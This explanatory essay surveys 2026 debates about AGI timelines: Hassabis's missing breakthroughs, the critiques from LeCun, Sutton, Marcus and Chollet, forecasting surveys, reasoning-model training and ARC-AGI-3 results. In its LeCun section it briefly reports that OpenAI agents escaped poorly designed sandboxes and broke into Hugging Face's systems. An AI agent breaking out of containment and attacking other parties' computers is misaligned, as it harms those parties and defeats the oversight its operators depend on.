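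The forum post about Hassabis argues that such dates have no good basis. Hassabis named several missing breakthroughs in January 2025 and immediately added that AGI was probably three to five years away, although he seemed unsure that his list was complete. The problems he listed are also old. Researchers were publishing papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning in the early 1990s, and in the 1950s the founders of the field hoped to make enormous progress in one summer. The post suggests forecasting each problem separately and predicts that this would lead most people to later dates.

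However, the age of a problem is a poor guide to how hard it will be to solve. Researchers had worked on machine reasoning for decades before progress came suddenly with the reasoning models of 2024. Patel drew a more cautious lesson from the same case in 2025. Training a model on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers sounds simple in retrospect, but by his count it took two years to get from GPT-4 to the first model that did it well, and he expected harder problems to take longer.

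A breakthrough may also happen gradually. In his December essay, Patel compared continual learning to learning from the context window, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers have been improving since. He expected companies to release an early version of continual learning in 2026 and to need another five to ten years to reach human level. If progress is that gradual, forecasters can measure it instead of guessing the date of a single discovery.

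Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, told Patel in 2025 that once AI is better at coding than any person, it will speed up research, and advances that seem due in 2032 will come years earlier. Patel now largely agrees. O'Neill is less sure, 张 reports, because AI may speed up only research with a clear, measurable goal. His example is Alec Radford, who chose to train GPT to predict text while DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games. Nobody could have found that goal by optimizing for an existing one, and if the next advance is similar, today's models may be unable to make it. Continual learning looks like the easier case, because a laboratory can test whether a model gets better at a job over a month without losing its other skills. It is much harder to write a test for the kind of invention Hassabis wants.

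## The view that a different kind of system is needed

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Gary Marcus and François Chollet have argued that language models are the wrong foundation for human-level AI, or at best a small part of it. Their arguments are different, though news stories often group them as skeptics. An experiment that refutes one argument may not affect the other three.

### LeCun on predicting the world

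LeCun considers language models useful but doesn't think they will lead to real intelligence, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He designed the convolutional neural network, which phone cameras and medical scanners still use, and shared the 2018 Turing Award. In late 2025, after about 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris.

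His argument starts from a difference between text and the physical world. A language model picks the next token from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000, so it can give each one a probability. Video has no such list, since even a small gray picture of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^157,826 forms. Much of what changes from one frame to the next, such as the movement of leaves, is both unpredictable and unimportant. If a model has to predict a single next frame, and training penalizes the squared error of each pixel, its best answer is the average of all the likely futures. For example, if a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the model will predict a faint ball in both places.

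AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) describes real-world data as "continuous, high-dimensional, and noisy" and says that generative methods, though successful with language, don't work well on it. The company wants to build systems that turn sensor data into an abstract summary without the unpredictable details, then predict the next summary instead of the next image. LeCun proposed a design of this kind, called JEPA, in 2022. An agent could use such a system as a world model to compare several plans before acting.

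Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports LeCun's view that language models cannot truly reason or plan and "can't predict the consequences of their actions". This broad claim is hard to reconcile with a result from September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions in which a player has to find out what each action does. LeCun also made a narrower claim in a lecture quoted by Fortune (2026), calling language systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", which games on a small grid do not test.

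LeCun has not softened his position since. In October, he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. Bad sandboxes explain how the agents got out, but attacking another company's computers also takes some planning. LeCun could reply that an agent working in software can try a command and see the result at once, so it needs less foresight than a robot carrying a glass.

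His claim about generative methods has also become harder to defend. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a generative model trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. The model is a transformer, like today's language models, and World Labs says it improves with more training compute. It can produce a minute of video that stays consistent in three dimensions, and it reconstructs real scenes from photographs better than specialized models. It avoids the faint-ball problem through diffusion, which turns random noise step by step into one possible future instead of an average of all of them. Generative methods can therefore handle continuous data much better than AMI's statement suggests. Still, a convincing video doesn't show that a model can pick out the details that matter for a decision. Pascale Fung of AMI argued at a machine learning conference in July that JEPA has a structural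 advantage over generative world models, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*.

LeCun has also predicted that world models will be the dominant kind of AI within three to five years, and that "nobody in their right mind" would then use today's type of language model (Tech Brew, 2025). The early end of that range is late 2028.

AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, from backers including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In June it had about a dozen people and no product. LeCun's research circle posted two papers in late May, according to Tech Times. One gave a formal proof about what JEPA can learn, and the other found that current world models are brittle.

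Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice president for world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors, and VentureBeat reports a partnership with the healthcare company Nabla. Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that world-model companies keep quiet so that rivals can't copy their plans. AMI has not yet shown a system that does something language models cannot.

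### Sutton on learning from experience

Sutton helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award. Supporters of scaling often cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that use a lot of computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. But Sutton doesn't think language models are the way to reach human-level AI, because they learn from what people have written instead of from their own experience.

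Rich Sutton thinks a mind has goals, acts, and learns from what happens next. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and he finds it strange that the field needs a special term for it. He and Javed, his former student, base this view on the "big world hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's beliefs about it are all approximations, which the agent has to keep correcting. If they are right, no amount of training before release is enough. They also call synthetic data (training examples produced by a computer) "a big mistake". Sutton credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence.

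In June 2026 Sutton argued that generative AI is good at imitation but can't evaluate its own output, and so can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. By the end of November, a model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is a discovery by any normal standard, so his claim was wrong as stated. But a computer can check every step of a proof, and developers had trained models on automatically checked tasks using reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field. In mathematics, then, outside checks provide some of the evaluation that Sutton thinks is missing. The proof is weaker evidence about whether a model can tell a good idea from a bad one where no checker exists. Sutton told Sequoia that the field is "weird" and he is not, and he shows no sign of moving towards the mainstream.

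His alternative is a design called OaK. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) presents it as a way to get AI "back on track" after the industry lost its way. Every part of an OaK agent keeps learning for as long as the agent runs. The agent also builds its own abstractions in five steps, which NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* lists. The table applies these steps to an imaginary household robot.

| Step | What the agent does | Example |
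|---|---|---|
| Feature | Builds a new description of its situation from simpler ones | "The kettle is full" |
| Subtask | Sets itself the goal of bringing that about | Get the kettle full |
| Option | Learns a way of acting that reaches the goal | Carry the kettle to the tap, fill it, stop |
| Model | Learns what usually follows from acting that way | It takes 20 seconds and the kettle gets heavy |
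| Planning | Uses the model to think in larger steps | Fill the kettle, boil it, make tea |

The agent can then build new features from the old ones and repeat the process at a higher level. If this worked, it would provide the hierarchical planning on Hassabis's list without anyone specifying the hierarchy by hand.

OaK also gives each weight its own step size, the number that sets how far one update can change the weight. Training programs usually set one step size for a whole network. An OaK agent would learn each step size by testing how much the resulting updates help on new data, so that weights holding stable knowledge could change slowly while others adapted quickly.

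Much of OaK is still a plan. Notes by galtay on the design include Sutton's estimates of progress. He considers some parts done, while others have "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". Others still could be finished only "if we could do continual deep learning and meta-learning", where meta-learning means learning how to learn. So OaK depends on solving continual learning, a problem that language model companies also face. Sutton is confident about it, and says the ideas behind a training method called continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting (the loss of old skills during new learning) "totally curable".

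Sutton and Javed left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab in Toronto. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that they hope to build an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses, and keeps learning without losing coherence. Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Amplify Partners invested in the company in December (Nichols, 2026, *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*). Oak Lab has published goals and a research direction, but no agent that comes close to meeting those goals.

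### Marcus on symbols

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks that reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols. A chess program stores the board as a list of pieces and squares, and its rule for bishops works in every position, including new ones. A language model that learned chess from written games is not guaranteed to keep such a record. It may play well for twenty moves and then try to move a piece it has already lost. Marcus therefore favors neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and wants their world models to be stored in explicit symbols.

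Gary Marcus had good evidence for this view in 2025. After GPT-5 came out that August, he reported that it still struggled to follow the rules of chess. In a New York Times essay, *How to Rethink A.I.*, he wrote that more data improves language models "only to a degree". That December he called them a "dress rehearsal" for AGI and complained that they make things up even when told not to (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025).

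An early reply to Marcus on the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that people don't have neat world models either, only messy habits of thought that approximate them when they work well. On this view, a language model's silly mistakes don't prove it lacks something people have. This is a fair answer to the claim that language models have no world model at all, but it doesn't make them more reliable.

Astra then did something very close to what Marcus had been asking for. The ARC Prize Foundation said Astra built the most precise symbolic model of unfamiliar environments the foundation had seen. In one game, Astra recorded the level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of several mechanisms, and matched each operation to the exact controls. Marcus (2026), who had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*.

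Marcus doubted how far the ability extends, though, and called its robustness "THE key question". He expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also pointed to ten tasks from a bet he made with Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had managed any of them, but he was writing on the day of Astra's release and, like other skeptics, had not had early access. He called his whole assessment very tentative.

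Marcus had already counted a success by a leading company as support for his view in an earlier essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, which a forum post on root.sx discusses. If he counts failures as evidence that models need symbols, and successes as evidence that they have them, it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. Astra supports the claim that a capable reasoner will use explicit symbols. But if it learned to write those notes through ordinary training, engineers don't have to build the symbols in, and language models were a better starting point than Marcus thought. OpenAI has not explained enough about Astra to settle whether it did.

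### Chollet on stored skills

Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, whatever the system is made of. By this measure, a high score earned through vast practice is weak evidence of intelligence. He argued that language models mostly store patterns for solving familiar problems and reapply them, so they should fail at simple puzzles unlike anything in their training data.

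Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019, and language models got few of them right until December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. Chollet accepted that o3 was a real advance and could adapt to new tasks, but he denied that it was AGI. He suggested that it succeeded by searching through possible lines of reasoning for each puzzle, which earlier language models had not done. Harder versions of the test followed. The third version came out in March 2026, and by September OpenAI was reporting a score of 99.9% for Astra.

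Of the four, Chollet has made the predictions that are easiest to check, and he has changed his assessment when the results changed. His original claim about language models holds for the models of 2023 but not for the systems that companies have since built from them. His definition is harder to satisfy than his tests, because it also takes into account the knowledge and practice that a system brings to a task. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra was trained on, so outsiders can't work out how efficiently it learned.

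### Abilities that appeared anyway

Critics said that reasoning, adapting to new problems and building models of an environment would need new foundations, but all three have appeared in systems that extend language models. This is the best reply to the four arguments, and it fits Amodei's view that apparent barriers disappear as models grow. Critics can answer that scale alone didn't produce these abilities, since developers also added reinforcement learning and harnesses with memory. But these additions look more like standard breakthroughs than a paradigm shift, because developers kept the pretrained network and built on it.

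The reply is strongest against Marcus's claim that engineers must design the symbols themselves and Chollet's claim that these systems can only reuse stored skills. It does not answer Marcus's question about robustness or show that models learn as efficiently as people. It only partly answers LeCun. Models can evidently plan in software and games, and Atlas shows that generative training can work on video, but neither result shows that a machine can handle an unfamiliar kitchen as well as a child.

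Astra can work out the rules of a game while playing, but this does little to weaken Sutton's argument, because the model's weights do not change and what it learned survives only in notes or in the context window. Amodei and Brockman think that may be enough. To refute Sutton, someone would have to show that a model with fixed weights, building only on its notes, can become as good at an unfamiliar job over several months as a person does.

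## How researchers and forecasters divide

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Of the 475 people who responded, about a fifth were students and 53% were in North America. Their main affiliation was a university for 67% and a corporate research group for 19%.

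So most respondents rejected the view that current methods are enough, but their answers don't show which of the other two views they held. A researcher who thinks AI needs one more invention would give the same answer as one who thinks language models are the wrong foundation. "Current AI approaches" is also vague. Some respondents may have thought only of bigger pretrained models, while others may have included the reasoning models that had just appeared.

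Other answers suggest that many respondents wanted a different kind of system. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough. Of those who answered questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques, the explicit rules and symbols that Marcus favors. But respondents chose their topics, and only slightly more than 55% chose reasoning, so the 61.8% is about 160 people, a third of the sample. They were probably more interested in reasoning methods than the other respondents. It is also unclear what "50% symbolic" would mean for a system like GPT-6 Astra, which writes its own symbolic notes.

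Few of these doubts were about whether human-level AI is possible. The 24 experienced researchers who led the study wrote in its chapter on AI with physical bodies that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance.

The survey's 76% figure is good evidence of what mostly academic researchers thought in early 2025, but much weaker evidence of what they think now. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the main shortcomings the survey found: long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events, causal reasoning and dealing with the real world. Astra has since worked out causes and effects in unfamiliar games, but continual learning is still unsolved.

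### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly to track how their opinions change. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

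Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also can't cost more than five times as much as human labor. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it first exists.

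The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' probabilities for each date by 0.8, to account for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The date with even odds overall is therefore between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

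Panelists expect modestly more from AI than they did in 2025. The institute asked them twice, nine months apart, to compare AI in 2040 with past technologies on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

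Some of the panel's forecasts already look too cautious. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened on April 20, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

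Progress in mathematics was even faster. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is only 4% a year. About a year later, an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems. A single early success doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable, but it is a reason to suspect that the panel's other dates are too late.

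The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, publishes much earlier dates and revises them often. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but that their medians were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of later dates.

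In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, then checked the scenario's numerical predictions and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%.

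Forecasters moved their dates earlier again during 2026. Most of the dates are for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is a harder target, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The table gives median dates for the first and the year the forecasters consider likely for the second.

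| Forecast made | Target | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change appears in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August dates come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which also gives their ranges. Lifland's was very wide, with a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance of none until after October 2070.

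*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November dates and a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The main reason for the change was a METR report estimating that progress at Anthropic had sped up, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. The surprise could mean that AGI is much closer than the group thought, but it also shows that the model predicted poorly even a few months ahead. The group published quickly and warned that its calculations might contain errors.

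One of the group's simpler methods shows how much these dates depend on uncertain inputs. Let u be the factor by which AI currently speeds up software engineers, and U the factor that would correspond to an Automated Coder. If the gain, u − 1, doubles every d months, the wait in months is:

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's central estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which give 21 months, or May 2028. But estimates of u, the speedup from AI, varied widely. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of four times, which is probably too high. If the other inputs stay the same, the date becomes May 2029 with a speedup of 1.2 and September 2027 with a speedup of four.

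The formula doesn't include any of the open problems. If an Automated Coder needs continual learning, for example, the method assumes that developers will solve it in time to keep the trend going.

### Why the dates are hard to compare

Forecasters who give different dates are often predicting different things. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% on the ten-ability definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. This target doesn't require the model to be affordable or to know how particular jobs work, but LEAP's definition does. Both forecasts could therefore be right if AI met Khoja's target in 2028 and LEAP's in 2050.

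RAND (2025) considers it plausible that AI will match or exceed people at "most economically useful cognitive work" between 2030 and 2040, possibly earlier. That is an easier target than matching people at 90% of the tasks in every occupation. Karpathy's October 2025 estimate of about a decade is harder to compare, and Khoja and Hiscott don't claim that their definition matches what he has in mind.

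François Chollet's forecast has moved too. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he brought it forward after Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's previous model had scored only 7.8%. He said progress was twice as fast as he had expected. The magazine gives no new date.

Wording can affect forecasts even when the targets are nearly the same. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers using two descriptions of human-level AI. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. An AI that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the second date should not be 69 years later. Respondents perhaps pictured isolated tasks in the first case and whole jobs, with their responsibilities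 and colleagues, in the second.

Forecasters also make different assumptions about what people will do. For its dates, the AI Futures Project assumes that companies go as fast as the technology allows, with no substantial deliberate slowdown. LEAP's panelists had to allow for regulation, wars and anything else that might delay AGI, which by itself would make their dates later.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Most of AAAI's respondents were academics, who usually can't train frontier models or see unreleased ones. Heads of AI companies can, but they also need investors to believe AGI is near. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to spend their careers forecasting it or working on its dangers, so surveys of those groups will tend to produce early dates.

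The forecasters also read and trust one another, so their similar dates are weaker evidence than if they had reached them separately. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counts continued predictions by company researchers as a small reason for earlier dates, and Kokotajlo partly defers to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt on how fast the speedup in coding is growing.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had moved to earlier dates in recent years, but that none seemed especially reliable. Errors have gone both ways. In 2022, AI researchers expected that AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Expert opinion therefore supports taking both early and late dates seriously, but not being confident in any particular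 year.

### What a date reveals about a single problem

If AGI requires solving several problems, the chance of solving all of them by a given year can't be higher than the chance of solving the hardest one. Khoja gives even odds that a model will pass 95% by the end of 2028. A model with full marks on the other nine abilities would still need more than half of the points for long-term memory storage to do so, so the forecast implies at least even odds of major progress on memory by then.

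We can infer much less from a late date. Suppose that AGI needs solutions to five independent problems, and a forecaster gives it a 50% chance by 2035. The forecaster may think each problem has an 87% chance of being solved by then, since 0.87⁵ is about 0.5, or may think four are certain to be solved and the fifth has a 50% chance. Someone with the first view would expect steady work on all five problems to help, while someone with the second would put nearly all the effort into one.

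The forum post about Hassabis therefore proposed forecasting each missing breakthrough separately. This would make disagreements easier to locate, but combining the answers is difficult. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a contest essay, similarly divided the path to cheap AI that can do nearly all valuable work into steps involving software, hardware and society, estimated a probability for each, and multiplied them. A reader objected that the steps are positively correlated. For instance, a large expansion of chip production and a fall in the cost of running AGI are likely to happen together, so the chance of both is higher than the product of their separate chances.

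Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, as the essay intended. Such probabilities are hard to estimate well, because forecasters can easily judge a late step by how hard it looks today instead of imagining that the earlier steps have already happened. If three problems each have a 70% chance of being solved by 2030, the chance of solving all three is 34% if they are independent, but 70% if one cause, such as AI that can do AI research, would solve either all of them or none.

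Forecasting each problem separately would require a test for each one and an estimate of how much solving it would help with the others. Khoja and Hiscott did part of this by grading each gap before giving a date, but they attached probabilities only to the total score.

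## Reasoning and planning in unfamiliar situations

Reasoning about unfamiliar situations is easier to test than most other open problems, and models' scores rose steeply in 2026. The main dispute now is whether the skill extends beyond games and proofs, where a program can check the result.

### How reasoning models work

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it produces, which may be too little for a hard problem if it has to answer immediately. Writing out intermediate steps first gives it more computation in total and lets it look back at earlier results in its context window. To multiply 47 by 86, for example, it can write down 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, and then it only has to add them.

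Researchers found in 2022 that asking a model to write out its reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, improved its answers. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technique began as outside software around GPT-3, became an internal OpenAI project known as Q* and later Strawberry, and then went on sale as the reasoning model o1.

The new part was training models to reason this way. OpenAI has kept its method private, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks only the final answers, and the training program compares each attempt's reward, r, with the rest of the group:

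A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If three of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. A is an attempt's reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so it is about 1.29 for each success and −0.77 for each failure. The size of A determines how much the training program changes the probability of each attempt's steps. If all eight attempts succeed, or all fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need tasks it can solve only some of the time.

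A model can learn to reason without being shown examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek's experimental model started writing much longer answers, checking its work and abandoning approaches that weren't working. Its score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Users of reasoning models can often choose to pay for more computation while the model answers.

### The doubts of 2023 to 2025

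Before reasoning models, simple planning puzzles were strong evidence that language models couldn't plan well. In one such puzzle, Blocksworld, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems in one 2023 test. When researchers disguised the puzzle by changing its vocabulary but not its logic, so that picking up a block became "attack", language models almost always failed. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested an early version of o1 in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, so it was much better at planning but still depended on familiar wording.

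In June 2025, Apple researchers renewed the doubts with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models larger and larger versions of four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Beyond a certain size, the models failed every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although their output limit allowed more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

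Critics replied that some of the puzzles were unfair. Moving a tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, too many for the models to write out. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Even a small error rate also makes a long solution likely to fail. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten disks. These objections explain many of the failures, but not the ones on puzzles whose solutions were short enough to write out. The Apple study was good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long exact procedures, and weaker evidence that they could not reason.

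### Games without instructions

François Chollet's first two sets of ARC puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, test whether a system can work out a rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows pairs of colored grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds on one from the second. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

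Those scores are hard to interpret because developers can use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a sign that models have seen a lot of ARC data. Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's color code, calling the number 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or explain the code.

ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of preparation harder. It has 135 games, and the 110 private ones deliberately use different mechanics from the 25 public ones. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors, and can use at most five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognizable pictures, and relied on ideas they expect everyone to have, such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity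 and characters that pursue goals.

The game doesn't explain what the controls do or how to win. The foundation divides the player's job into four parts:

| Part | What the player has to do |
|---|---|
| Exploration | Try actions to get information |
| Modeling | Work out rules that predict what each action will do |
| Goal-setting | Decide what to aim for without being told |
| Planning and execution | Find a series of actions that gets there, and change it if something unexpected happens |

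The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The designers rejected any later level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The score depends on how many actions the player uses. If a person needs h actions for a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, up to 1.15. As ARC Prize explains, matching the human number earns 100%, taking twice as many actions earns 25%, and taking ten times as many would earn 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them without lowering its score. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the score, so a player who never finishes it can get at most 66.7%.

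A model can therefore finish every level and still score low because it used more actions than the human baseline. A score of 62.7%, for instance, could mean that a model finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it played some levels well and failed others.

To set the human baseline, the foundation tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The baseline for each level is the median of only those who completed it, so it is harder to match than a typical tester's performance.

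### From below 1% to nearly 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identified three common ways these newer models failed. They detected what an action did in one place but didn't infer a general rule from it. They mistook the game for a familiar one. They sometimes beat a level without learning how the game worked, so their success didn't help them on the next level.

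GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July with the standard harness. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score should be compared with the 62.7%, not with the 99.9% that headlines often used. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still a very large improvement in about two months.

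Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). Both figures come from a run with the second harness. Astra could not have won by trying everything, since that would have taken far more actions than people need.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the same kind of harness. Faisal also reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate contest for open-source systems with 72.56%. That is higher than Astra's score with the standard harness, although the contest used a different set of private games. Contestants can design a system specifically for these games, and Tufa's score shows how well such a system can do without being as general as Astra.

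### What the harnesses show about memory

The July version of the standard harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 pictures at once. In a long game, it would lose the record of the experiments that had taught it the rules.

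OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its private reasoning and had old material summarized instead of deleted. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness. Sol's weights were the same in both tests, which means forgetting caused much of what had looked like poor reasoning.

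Astra shows the same effect more strongly. With the standard harness, ARC Prize reports that Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. Maximum effort also cost less, about $26,000 instead of $48,000, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves. With the second harness, effort hardly mattered. TNW notes that Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". That setting would leave little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit presumably came from a better record of the game itself.

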